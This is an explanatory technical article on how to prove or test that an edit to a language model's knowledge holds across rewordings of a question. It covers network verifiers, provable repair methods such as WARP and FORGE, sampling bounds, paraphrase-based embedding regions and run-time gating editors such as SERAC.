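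The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But these tasks differ greatly from verifying a language model. One benchmark tests transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but its two image classifiers have only two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers made them small because transformers are hard to verify. The language benchmark uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, whose inputs are sentence embeddings of 30 numbers. The proofs don't cover the larger model that produces the embeddings.

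Size is only part of the difficulty, since the competition also includes an image network with 138 million parameters. Transformers are also hard to verify because of attention, the operation that lets each word's representation draw on the other words. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but attention also multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes how verifiers handle these products. A verifier tracks a range for each quantity and replaces the product's curved surface with two flat ones, one that never falls below it and one that never rises above it, because flat surfaces are easier to compute with in later layers.

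For example, suppose $q$ and $k$ both lie between −1 and 1. The older method bounds their product from above by $q - k + 1$. At $q = 1$ and $k = -1$, this bound is 3, although the product is −1. The mirror-image bound, $-q + k + 1$, is exact at that corner but equals 3 at the opposite one. Averaging the two gives a bound of 1 everywhere. The gaps between the bounds and the true values build up from layer to layer, and when they grow too large, the verifier can't rule out violations that don't exist. Liu and colleagues search for the mix of the two bounds that gives the tightest result at the output. In six-layer models, their method certified ranges up to 3.6 times as wide as the older method could.

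Their tests used sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and a compact four-layer language model called TinyBERT, and they varied the embedding of one word at a time. Rewording the prime minister question can change every word and the number of words. "Who is the UK PM?" and "Who runs the government in London these days?" have different lengths, so a range around the embeddings of one can't include the other. A proof over $R_J$ would therefore have to treat each length separately.

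Trying every text is also impractical. The number of texts grows exponentially with their length, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, and any sound verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. The paper concludes that practical verification needs sets of inputs with a compact description, such as all strings that match a simple pattern. But nobody could find such a description for the rewordings of a question, which is why a judge was used.

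A judge of the kind described so far would complicate the formula further. The stop-sign specification can set $x_1 = x_2$ because both networks take the same pixels. Two language models often divide the same text into different tokens, so the specification would also need rules for which token sequences spell the same string. The formula would have to encode the converter that turns the question into a statement, the entailment judge's two runs on each pair, and the way the edited model writes its answer one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it.

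*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reaches the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by making a much narrower claim. After training, it removes the model's normalization steps and replaces some attention heads (separate units of the attention operation) with short programs, then verifies a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks over a declared set of 1,280 prompts. Ladner and colleagues cite a more ambitious 2026 paper on verifying large GPT models. For now, though, a proof covering every input a language-model judge accepts seems realistic only if both the judge and the edited model are tiny.

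Even then, the proof would be only as reliable as the verifier. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to output proofs of their positive results that other programs could check.

### Repairing a list of accepted inputs

A finite list avoids most of these problems, because the judge only has to run on each input and no solver has to analyze it. Suppose a paraphrase generator writes 1,000 versions of the prime minister question and the judge accepts 700. A provable repair method then looks for an edit that guarantees the new answer on all 700. If the judge rejects "Who was the UK prime minister in 2025?" and the old model answers it correctly, that question can go on a second list of questions whose answers the edit should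 preserve.

WARP, which Hsu and colleagues released in April 2026, works with two such lists. It repairs classifiers, so the model in our example would have to answer questions by choosing from a fixed set of politicians' names. WARP changes the weights of one layer, just before the final classification layer. The earlier layers stay the same, so the edited layer always receives the same numbers for a given text. The gap is the score of the desired label minus the highest score of any other label. If it is positive, the model gives the desired answer.

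Let $\beta$ be the numbers that describe the change to the weights. WARP finds them by solving

$$\min_{\beta,\,\xi}\;\; \frac{\rho}{2}\|\beta\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \xi_i$$

subject to

$$\langle a_i, \beta\rangle + \xi_i \ge \gamma_s - \text{gap}_i, \qquad \langle p_j, \beta\rangle \ge \gamma_h - \text{gap}_j, \qquad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The margin constraints on the left require a gap of at least $\gamma_s$, set to 1 in the experiments, for each text $i$ on the repair list. The vector $a_i$ gives the rate at which the text's gap grows as $\beta$ changes. The preservation constraints in the middle require a smaller margin, $\gamma_h = 0.3$, for each text $j$ on the second list. The slack $\xi_i$ allows a repair to fall short of its margin, with a penalty weighted by $\lambda$, and $\rho$ sets the penalty for large changes to the weights. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers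 handle efficiently.

The repair and preservation constraints can conflict, as in this toy case with a single adjustable number, $\beta$. Suppose "Who is the UK PM?" has a gap of −0.4, which grows by 2 for each unit of $\beta$, and a question to be preserved has a gap of 0.8, which shrinks by 1 per unit. Raising the first gap to 1 requires $\beta \ge 0.7$, but keeping the second at 0.3 or more requires $\beta \le 0.5$. The preservation constraint has no slack, so if $\lambda$ is high enough, the solution is $\beta = 0.5$, which leaves the repair gap at 0.6, short of the required margin by 0.4. The model now gives the new answer, but WARP doesn't count it as repaired. A real layer has many more numbers to adjust, which makes such conflicts easier to avoid.

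The program treats the gap as a linear function of the weights, but this is only an approximation because a nonlinear activation function comes between the layer's output and the final scores. The vectors $a_i$ and $p_j$ are slopes at the current weights and are accurate only for small changes. WARP therefore solves the program, updates the weights, recomputes the slopes and repeats. It stops successfully once the true gap of every text on the repair list, computed by running the changed network, is at least 1. The guarantee for the repair list therefore doesn't depend on the approximation, but it applies only if the loop reaches that point.

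The preservation guarantee is weaker, because the program enforces it only on the approximate gaps. In one sentiment model, 2 of the 800 preserved texts ended up slightly below the 0.3 margin, and in another, 14 did, but all of them kept their labels. Hsu and colleagues found these cases by measuring the gaps after the edit. This check takes little compute for a finite list and is worth doing for any edit of this kind.

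Texts outside the lists are a bigger concern. On four classifiers, WARP repaired every text on lists of 47 to 108. On new texts altered by the same six attack methods, the repaired models were right only 44.1% to 69.0% of the time, which was better than before the repair but far from a guarantee. On ordinary texts from neither list, accuracy fell from 98–99% to between 83.8% and 92.7%. Lengthening the repair list improved results on new attacks but caused 5 to 10 percentage points of that fall. Without a preservation list, accuracy on ordinary texts dropped to nearly zero.

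In the prime minister example, the guarantee would cover only the 700 listed questions. If the judge later accepted another question, the proof wouldn't apply to it. The guarantee is much narrower than one about $R_J$, but anyone can read the list.

Hsu and colleagues repaired four classifiers, two of which were trained for textual entailment, the task an entailment judge performs. An owner could in principle use the same method to correct a judge on pairs it is known to misclassify. The correction would change $R_J$, so any claim about the old region would need checking again.

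### A model that judges outputs

*FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, adapts the method to models that write text. It changes the output layer, which turns the model's internal state at each position into a score for every possible next token. If $h$ is that state and $W_a$ and $W_b$ are the weights for two tokens, their scores differ by $(W_a - W_b)^\top h$. No activation function follows, so the difference is linear in the weights without any approximation. For the prime minister edit, a constraint could require the token that begins "Andy" to outscore the one that begins "Keir" by a set margin at the start of the answer. The constraint would be exact for each listed question.

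FORGE was designed to remove toxic text and uses a classifier to score the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. The model first continues a prompt. FORGE scores longer and longer portions of the continuation until the toxicity score passes 0.1, then leaves out nearby tokens one at a time to find the one most responsible. It tries up to 30 tokens in that position and uses the classifier to sort them into acceptable and toxic. A quadratic program then changes the output layer so that the model's score for its top acceptable token is at least 0.1 higher than its scores for the selected toxic ones. Other constraints protect earlier repairs and the model's top choices on neutral prompts. Finally, the model writes the whole text again, and FORGE keeps the change only if the toxicity score has risen by no more than 0.02.

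That last check provides FORGE's first certificate. If $\phi$ is the toxicity score of the full text and $W^{(s)}$ the weights after the $s$-th accepted change for a prompt, then

$$\phi\big(y(x; W^{(s)})\big) \le \phi\big(y(x; W^{(s-1)})\big) + 0.02.$$

FORGE allows up to 15 repairs per prompt, so the certificate alone would allow the toxicity score to rise by up to 0.30 in total. It doesn't guarantee that the final text falls below the 0.1 threshold, or even that toxicity goes down. Two other certificates are exact and cover the margins between tokens, but only at the repaired and protected positions.

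The measured results were much better than the first certificate requires. With this repair method, average toxicity on 1,886 new prompts fell by 70.9% to 90.1% in five models of up to 3 billion parameters. These reductions are test results, and the guarantees cover only the prompts used in the repair. Hsu and colleagues describe extending the guarantees to unseen inputs as a next step.

FORGE uses a model to judge outputs, whereas $J$ judges inputs. An edit could use both, with $J$ determining which questions the guarantee covers and an output judge determining whether each answer is acceptable. This would help with the problem of the single target, because an output judge given the new fact could accept "It's been Andy Burnham since July", and also "false" when someone asks whether Keir Starmer is still prime minister. The output judge's errors would have a different effect from those of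 $J$. If it mistook a wrong answer for a right one, the certificate would still hold, but the user would get the wrong answer. The same is true of FORGE when the toxicity classifier gives an offensive text a low score.

### Sampling the region

Sampling cannot establish for certain how the edit behaves on any particular untested input, but it does provide information about accepted wordings that nobody has listed. Verification researchers accept a similar tradeoff. Two tools in the 2026 competition include methods based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique for bounding errors from samples. Ladner and colleagues note that one tool's version scales better to large networks but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

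For an edit, the procedure is simple. A paraphrase generator produces versions of the edited question at random. The judge discards those it doesn't match to $x_e$, and the process continues until it has accepted, for example, 300. The edited model answers each one, and somebody counts the failures. Repeats stay in, because removing them would change how often each wording appears. Let $p$ be the share of failures that the edited model would show if the process ran forever. The chance that one random accepted question gets the right answer is $1 - p$, so the chance that 300 independent ones all do is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

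$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%.$$

If the edit failed on more than 1% of accepted questions, a sample of 300 would contain no failures less than 5% of the time. So after 300 successes without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the edit fails on at most about 1% of accepted questions. When there are no failures, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 successes. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

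This calculation doesn't depend on the model's size or require access to its weights. Whether a 1% bound is good enough depends on the use. If a million people ask the question, up to 10,000 of them could get the wrong answer within that bound.

The sample must also be new, because success on questions used to compute the edit is no evidence about other questions. WARP's perfect results on its repair lists, for example, were little evidence of how it would do on new attack texts. Even with fresh samples, repeated attempts can produce a pass by chance. If an owner makes ten edits, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and tests each on a new sample of 300 questions, the chance that at least one passes without a failure is about 40%. Reporting only a passing edit would be misleading, so an owner who plans several attempts should set a stricter confidence level for each.

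The most serious limitation is that the bound applies only to one generator's distribution. Suppose the edited model fails whenever someone asks the question in Welsh, and the judge accepts Welsh versions. If they make up 0.5% of the accepted samples, the model still has a 22% chance of passing all 300. If the generator writes only in English, the test will miss the problem however many samples the owner draws. The bound also doesn't apply to someone who searches for a wording that brings back the old answer, because that person isn't choosing questions at random. The test also leaves out any rewording that the judge wrongly rejects.

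Questions from real users are a better source than a generator, if the owner has permission to use them. The judge would select the questions that match the edited one, and the bound would then apply to the wordings people actually use. The owner should take at most one question from each person to keep the samples close to independent. Even this bound can go out of date, because the wordings people use change. "Is it still Starmer?" is probably common in the weeks after a change of prime minister and rare a year later, so a test on last year's questions may miss the failures that matter during the next handover.

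## Geometric regions built around paraphrases

A proof over a list covers only the wordings on that list, and a random sample yields only a probability. In much of the research on verifying text classifiers, researchers instead generate paraphrases of a sentence, embed them, draw a shape around the embeddings, and try to prove that the classifier gives the same output everywhere inside. The shape contains infinitely many points, so the proof may cover wordings that nobody generated, but it may also cover sentences with a different meaning. Both can happen because of the embedding gap, the mismatch between regions and sentences.

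### The shapes and their costs

Let $x_0$ be the embedding of the edited question, a list of $m$ numbers. The simplest shape is a ball, which contains every point within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x_0$ and doesn't use the paraphrases. Verifiers often measure distance by the largest difference in any single coordinate, which turns the ball into a cube with sides of length $2\epsilon$. WARP certifies a radius around an internal representation, which also defines a ball.

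A hyper-rectangle, or box, runs from the smallest value among the paraphrase embeddings to the largest in each of the $m$ coordinates, so it can be long in one direction and thin in another. It takes only $2m$ numbers to describe, and every common verifier accepts it.

A box whose sides must be parallel to the axes fits loosely around points that lie along a diagonal. Casadio and colleagues therefore rotate the embeddings before drawing the box. They use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the directions in which the points vary most, and these become the new axes. The rotation makes the box tighter without changing the distances between points.

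The convex hull is the smallest shape that contains the points and has no dents or holes. It consists of all weighted averages of the points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. It is the most precise of the four shapes, but building it from $p$ points in $m$ dimensions takes on the order of $p^{m/2}$ steps. For seven sentences in 30 dimensions, that is $7^{15}$, or almost 5 trillion steps. Casadio and colleagues also consider zonotopes, shapes made by adding line segments together. The number of steps needed to build one grows only as $m \cdot p$, but the most precise verifiers don't accept zonotopes in practice.

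### A box that contains another question

A two-dimensional example shows how a region can include the wrong sentence. Suppose an embedding model puts "Who is the UK prime minister?" at (1, 1), "Who is the UK PM?" at (2, 3) and "Who heads the British government?" at (4, 4). The box around them runs from 1 to 4 in both directions.

Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives a tighter box. Apart from a scale factor, the new coordinates of a point $(x, y)$ are $x + y$ and $y - x$. For the three paraphrases, $x + y$ runs from 2 to 8 and $y - x$ from 0 to 1, and these limits define the rotated box. The convex hull is the triangle with the paraphrases at its corners. A ball centered on the edited question needs a radius of 4.24 to reach the farthest paraphrase. The table shows which shapes contain three other questions, whose positions are also invented.

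| Question | Position | Ball | Box | Rotated box | Hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the UK prime minister in 2025? | (3.5, 1.5) | inside | inside | outside | outside |
| Who is the Irish prime minister? | (1.2, 1.8) | inside | inside | inside | outside |
| Who is the UK's deputy prime minister? | (2.4, 2.6) | inside | inside | inside | inside |
| *Area of the shape* | | 56.5 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |

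Suppose the rest of the model answers "Andy Burnham" whenever the score $y - x + 1$ is positive. All three paraphrases get this answer. To check a whole box, a verifier only has to find the corner with the lowest score. In the plain box, that corner is (4, 1), where the score is −2, so the proof fails. In the rotated box, $y - x$ is never below 0, so the lowest score is 1 and the proof succeeds.

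The model is the same in both cases, so only the tighter shape made the proof possible. But the rotated box also contains the Irish question, so the proof guarantees that the model will answer it with "Andy Burnham". Even the convex hull, the tightest possible convex shape, contains the question about the deputy.

### The trade-off between proof and coverage

Casadio and colleagues tested these shapes on two sets of English questions. R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 entries, half of which ask, clearly or ambiguously, whether the user is talking to a machine. A chatbot should answer those truthfully. The other set has 2,917 questions, including 1,417 medical queries that a chatbot might do better to decline. The robot questions are mostly different wordings of similar meanings, while the medical queries vary widely in meaning.

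For each set, a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons takes a 30-number sentence embedding and predicts whether the question belongs to the class that needs special handling. It was right on about 94% of test questions in both sets. Casadio and colleagues drew a box around each sentence in that class and its altered versions. The alterations included typos, changes to a word or the word order, and whole-sentence rewrites by a language model. They call these boxes semantic subspaces to distinguish them from fixed-radius cubes, which are drawn without regard to meaning.

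They measure verifiability, the share of shapes for which the verifier finds a proof, and generalisability, the share of newly generated rewordings whose embeddings fall inside at least one shape. The table gives both for the ordinary classifier, with ERAN as the verifier. The paraphrase boxes use word-level changes for the robot questions, and for the medical ones they use rewrites by Polyjuice, a language model trained to alter sentences.

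| Shapes | Robot: proved | Robot: rewordings inside | Medical: proved | Medical: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, $\epsilon = 0.005$ | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around paraphrases | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box around the whole class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

The small cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no rewordings. The medical ones contain 10 of 11,209, so reporting only the 97.86% would be badly misleading. Making the cubes ten times as wide multiplies their volume by $10^{30}$ and makes almost all the proofs fail.

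Boxes around paraphrases do better on both measures than the larger cubes. For the robot questions, the boxes and cubes have similar volumes, so the difference comes from the shape and not just the size. The 47.67% counts rewordings inside any box, whether or not that box was proved. Only 1.80% of the boxes were proved, so the guarantee covers far fewer rewordings.

Training can make more boxes provable. At each step, Casadio and colleagues searched the box for the point the classifier handled worst and trained on it. Under a more precise verifier, Marabou, this training raised the share of robot boxes proved from 11.69% to 45.12% and the share of medical boxes proved from 61.57% to 82.24%. Just adding the Polyjuice paraphrases to the training data lowered the medical share to 38.22%.

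In a later experiment with more kinds of rewording, the same training raised the share of relevant test questions that the robot classifier caught from 91.29% to 98.63%. But its precision, the share of flagged questions that were relevant, fell from 95.68% to 84.97%. With a much larger embedding model, precision fell from 96.74% to 60.18%. An edit trained to hold throughout a box would probably also apply to unrelated questions.

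The choice of verifier matters about as much as the training. These are the results for the medical classifier trained on Polyjuice boxes:

| Verifier | Shape | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | rotated boxes | 88.41% |
| Marabou | rotated boxes | 82.24% |
| ERAN | rotated boxes | 57.36% |
| CORA | zonotopes | 55.73% |
| CORA | rotated boxes | 29.10% |

The first three rows use the same boxes and classifier. ERAN and CORA rely on looser bounds than the other two verifiers. At least 31% of the boxes satisfied the property, but ERAN could not prove it. Zonotopes nearly doubled CORA's rate, and Casadio and colleagues expect them to help the more precise verifiers too.

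These boxes have since become a standard test. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the competition's language benchmark used 1,080 of them and gave verifiers 20 seconds for each.

### When the paraphrase changes the question

A box stands for one meaning only if the paraphrasing preserves meaning and the embedding model puts similar sentences close together and different ones far apart. Casadio and colleagues point out that most verification papers take both conditions for granted.

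The first assumption fails in the earlier example, where Vicuna turned a question about chatting to a human into one about enjoying conversation. A box drawn around all the paraphrases contains this one, however good the embedding model is. Vicuna also turned "How long will I be contagious?" into "How many years will I be contagious?" and "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!"

Some of the rule-based changes, such as adding "not" or putting verbs into the past tense, are inherently risky because they can change a sentence's meaning. The past-tense rule produces "Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?", which may still deserve the same reply as the original. But it also turns the edited question into "Who was the UK prime minister?", and a box around that sentence could include questions about every former prime minister.

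Two people rated 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. They judged that 78% and 70% of Vicuna's rewrites of the robot questions kept the right label and that 20% and 24% lost it, and they were unsure about the rest. They judged that 88% and 74% of its medical rewrites kept the label. Rule-based changes did better, keeping the label in 85% to 98% of cases.

These figures are rough because the raters often disagreed about which sentences had changed. Their agreement on labels was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect. They did agree on one case, in which a paraphrase replaced "you" with "it". Both raters scored the two sentences as highly similar, but the paraphrase asked about computers in general instead of the chatbot.

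### Embedding error and filtering

Casadio and colleagues introduced the embedding error, the share of shapes that the verifier has proved for one class but that contain at least one sentence from another. The worst result among the robot questions was 3 boxes out of 3,400, or 0.09%, and there were no such boxes among the medical questions. One box for questions about being a robot contained "You a chump", an altered version of "Are you a chump?".

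They conclude that the problem is real but not severe. That may be too optimistic, because only about 740 of the 3,400 boxes had a proof in that experiment, and the rate among those was closer to 0.4%.

More seriously, the test uses only altered versions of sentences that started in the other class. A Vicuna paraphrase of a robot question that lost the original meaning counts as a success for generalisability, not as an embedding error. Vicuna supplied about four paraphrases per robot question. If each has a 20% chance of losing its label, and the failures are independent, then $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, of the boxes contain at least one paraphrase that lost its label. The failures probably cluster on awkward sentences, which would lower this figure, but it would still be far above 0.09%.

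Casadio and colleagues also tried filtering the paraphrases before drawing the boxes, keeping only those whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the original's embedding. Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. With the smallest embedding model, the filter kept 67.00% of Vicuna's rewrites of the robot questions and 99.24% of the word-level changes.

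The second number is worrying. The six kinds of word-level change, one of which adds a negation, seem to be equally common in the data. If so, more than 95% of the negated sentences must have passed, even if every discarded sentence was negated.

| Measure | Robot, unfiltered | Robot, filtered | Medical, unfiltered | Medical, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes proved | 15.92% | 21.89% | 70.61% | 73.47% |
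| Rewordings in proved boxes | 19.00% | 21.65% | 70.05% | 70.60% |
| Boxes with an embedding error | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Filtering made the boxes smaller, but the proved boxes covered slightly more rewordings because there were more of them. The rise in embedding errors from 1 to 3 is too small to mean much. Coverage would probably be lower on questions that people think of for themselves, since the rewordings tested here come from the same original sentences and the same methods as the boxes.

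### Attempts to narrow the gap

Much of the recent evidence suggests that a better threshold wouldn't fix the filter. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) argues that embeddings of negated queries often retain the concept the query excludes, and proposes representing each text as a subspace instead of a point. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compared different embeddings of the same sentences and found that the distance between them was a poor guide to the information they shared.

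*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) compared geometric methods with an entailment judge at deciding whether a sentence contains a given proposition. Five geometric methods failed on 48 sentences, including one that tried to rebuild a sentence's embedding from the embeddings of its propositions. Some of the five mostly measured length. The judge was accurate on the same task.

One improvement is therefore to use a language model as a judge to filter the paraphrases. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) does this when testing safety classifiers, keeping only the paraphrases that the judge says have the same meaning. For the prime minister edit, such a judge should remove "Who was the UK prime minister?" before the box is drawn. That would help with the first assumption but not the second, because the judge checks only the sentences used to build the box, not other inputs that fall inside it.

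Another approach is to change the region's shape. Bedratyuk (2026), in *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space*, generated over 300,000 sentences from templates and found that the embeddings of similar sentences lie near curved surfaces, with quadratic and cubic surfaces fitting better than flat ones. If the embeddings of natural paraphrases do too, a box or convex hull around them will include much space away from those surfaces. A curved region would fit more closely but be harder to verify.

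*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) found that verified balls around training images of handwritten digits contained none of the test images. The paper instead defines a region by which neurons are active and which are inactive. A single verified pattern covered up to 84% of the test images of a digit. Because such a region depends on the network being tested, an edit to a language model could move the region by changing the neurons that define it.

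Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied rotated boxes to much larger models by drawing them just before the final layer. Only a weighted sum and a function that always increases remain after that point, so the worst corner has a simple formula:

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b.$$

Here $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the limits of the box in coordinate $i$, $w_i$ is the weight, and $b$ is a constant. Checking a box takes one pass through the coordinates, even for a classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

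Attempting the proof took little compute, but the box built around 9,900 harmful prompts contained only 23% of new ones. Splitting it into several boxes raised this to 28% at best. Every proof failed, in part because the classifiers already gave very low scores to some of the harmful prompts used to build the boxes. For a model edit, this approach would make proofs feasible on larger models but would not solve the problem of coverage.

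When a proof fails, the verifier can supply a point in the box but not a sentence. Kezins and colleagues call it fundamentally impossible to turn such a point back into a prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last token in standard left-to-right language models, so information loss isn't the obstacle.

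They also recovered exact prompts from the states at every position. Their algorithm works through the positions in order, trying tokens in each until the state matches. For ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 500,000 attempts, far fewer than trying every possible text would take.

This helps only with points that come from a text, and almost none of the points in a box do. The algorithm also requires the state at every position, while a sentence embedding is a single list of numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last state to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise starts from the states at every position and treats efficient computation as the remaining difficulty.

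### What a proof over a shape covers

Let $E$ be the embedding model, $S$ the shape and $N$ the part of the edited model that comes after the embedding. A proof over $S$ then establishes that

$$\text{for every sentence } x:\quad E(x) \in S \;\Rightarrow\; N(E(x)) = y_e.$$

The box covers a definite set of sentences. The set is too large to list, but we can test any given sentence by embedding it and checking whether the result lies inside the box. In effect, the embedding model and the box together form a classifier, which is much easier to verify than an entailment classifier but also cruder. If the edit changes $E$, the sentences' embeddings move and the proof no longer applies to them.

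Casadio and colleagues can tolerate some unwanted sentences inside a box because their classifier is a safety filter, and a false alarm only makes the chatbot decline a harmless question. If a box for the prime minister edit also contained questions about Ireland, users who asked them would get false answers.

Running an entailment judge on sentences inside the box could reveal such cases, but excluding them from the stated guarantee wouldn't change the model's answers. The owner has to correct the model, and the box has to shrink so that the new proof doesn't require the model to repeat the old mistake. Casadio and colleagues describe an algorithm that moves one side of the box just far enough to exclude an unwanted sentence, choosing the side whose move excludes the fewest wanted ones. In the two-dimensional example, moving any side of the rotated box far enough to exclude the Irish question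 also excludes at least one of the three paraphrases.

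## Using the judge at run time to decide when an edit applies

The methods so far change the model and then look for proof or evidence that it gives the new answer throughout the judged region. The owner could instead leave the model unchanged and run the judge on every question. If the judge matches a question to "Who is the UK prime minister?", the system returns "Andy Burnham"; otherwise, the model answers. The component that makes this choice is called a gate.

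### A guarantee that needs no verifier

Let $f$ be the unchanged model and $f'$ the whole system, gate included. Then

$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } J(x_e, x) = \text{yes} \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The specification requires $f'(x) = y_e$ whenever the judge outputs yes, which is the first line of this definition. The guarantee therefore holds by construction for every text in $R_J$, including wordings that nobody has thought of. The second line also guarantees locality, since the system's answers outside $R_J$ are the same as before the edit. Verifiers can handle only tiny judges and models, but this argument works for networks of any size because it doesn't depend on their internals.

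The argument works equally well for a terrible judge, even one that accepts every text. Whether the user gets a correct answer now depends on the gate:

| Question | If the judge accepts | If the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Who's the PM of Britain atm? | "Andy Burnham", correct | "Keir Starmer", out of date |
| Who was the UK prime minister in 2025? | "Andy Burnham", false | "Keir Starmer", correct |

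Every error that the edit adds or fails to fix therefore comes from the judge. Some of these errors occur even when the judge's verdict is right, because of the relation it tests for. For example, a judge that tests for same meaning should reject "Write a paragraph on how Britain is governed", but the old model then writes the paragraph and may well name Starmer.

When several edits are stored, the judge may match a question to more than one. For example, after the next change of prime minister, a memory that still held the Burnham edit would contain two answers to the same question. The system needs a rule for choosing between matching edits, and each edit's guarantee covers only the questions for which the rule selects that edit.

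The guarantee also assumes that the deployed program runs the gate. Singh found a violation of this assumption while auditing INLAY, an editor whose gate had three checks. A scoring program applied all three, but the function that generated answers applied only one. Fixing the bug changed the affected overall scores by no more than 0.003, so the bug did little harm here. The same bug would have made the guarantee false in a system that relied on it.

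### SERAC and its second model

SERAC, the editor that Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the model for many later gated designs. It stores edits as text in an edit memory, for example "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". A scope classifier $g$ estimates the probability that a new input falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second language model $h$, called the counterfactual model, reads that edit together with the input and writes the answer. With $z^*$ as the best-matching edit, the system computes

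$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} h(z^*, x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) \ge 0.5 \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Mitchell and colleagues trained the classifier on pairs of edits and inputs labeled as in or out of scope. The faster version embeds the two texts separately and turns the distance between them into a probability. A slower version processes both texts together, as an entailment classifier does. On a hard set of questions, it raised SERAC's accuracy on in-scope inputs from 92.1% to 98.3%. Processing the texts together helps most when they differ in one detail, such as 105,000 deaths in one claim and 111,000 in another.

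SERAC needs the second model because its broad definition of scope includes questions like "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", for which the stored answer is wrong. The second model can answer "the UK". But the definition above then no longer fixes the output to $y_e$. It guarantees that $h$ will answer every accepted question, but not that the answer will be right.

Because the two parts are separate, Mitchell and colleagues could measure their errors separately. These are the accuracies on the hard question set, using the faster classifier:

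| Inputs | Scope classifier | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| In scope, easy | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| In scope, hard | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| Out of scope, easy | 99.6% | 12.3% |
| Out of scope, hard | 96.7% | 4.2% |

Most failures on hard in-scope questions came from the classifier. The second model's low scores in the last two rows matter only when the classifier wrongly accepts a question, but then its answer is nearly always wrong. In a fact-checking test, the classifier correctly rejected only 70.6% of the hard out-of-scope claims.

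SERAC did much worse when Chen and colleagues tested it on a dataset it had not seen in training. It left 89.3% of answers unchanged when a question replaced the edit's subject with a similar one, but only 33.1% when the question asked for a different fact about the same subject. The classifier had apparently learned to look for the subject's name. Adding similar but unrelated questions to its training data raised the 33.1% to 63.4%.

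After the Boris Johnson edit, the second model answered "Is it true that Boris Johnson is the Prime Minister of the UK?" with "Boris Johnson". It got all 512 questions of this form wrong. Chen and colleagues blame its small size and narrow training data, so a modern model would probably do better.

Their own editor, EREN, uses the base model both to decide whether an edit applies and to write the answer. A prompt shows the model the most relevant stored edits and tells it to say so if they don't answer the question. In that case, the model answers again without them. EREN left 95.9% of the same-subject answers unchanged and got every "Is it true" question right. But the model still writes its answers freely, so the design doesn't guarantee that they are correct or even match the edit. To get the full guarantee, an owner has to return a fixed answer, which works well only if the judge accepts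 just the questions that answer fits.

### Distance thresholds as gates

A simpler gate measures how far a question is from the edit. Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, used about 100 paraphrases of each edit, written by a language model. Their gate averages the paraphrases' representations, which are either the language model's internal activations or separate embeddings, to find a center $\mu$. It applies the edit to a new question $x$ with representation $E(x)$ if

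$$\|E(x) - \mu\| < \epsilon.$$

The accepted region is a ball. A verifier would have to account for every point in it, while a gate only has to check the point that corresponds to the user's question.

When SAKE's gate accepts a question, the system adjusts the model's final internal state instead of returning a stored answer. It multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant, both chosen so that states typical of the old fact end up with the same average and spread as states typical of the new one. The model then continues writing from the adjusted state. As with SERAC, the gate determines when the edit applies but doesn't guarantee that the answer will be correct.

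Increasing the threshold $\epsilon$ extends the edit to more rewordings but also to more unrelated questions. With the setting that Scialanga and colleagues chose for Llama 2 7B, SAKE gave the new answer to 82.0% of paraphrases and scored 85.6% on keeping unrelated answers unchanged. They used a threshold of 6.75 on CounterFact, but 5.5 and 5.3 for two models on another benchmark. A threshold chosen on one collection of edits may therefore work poorly on another.

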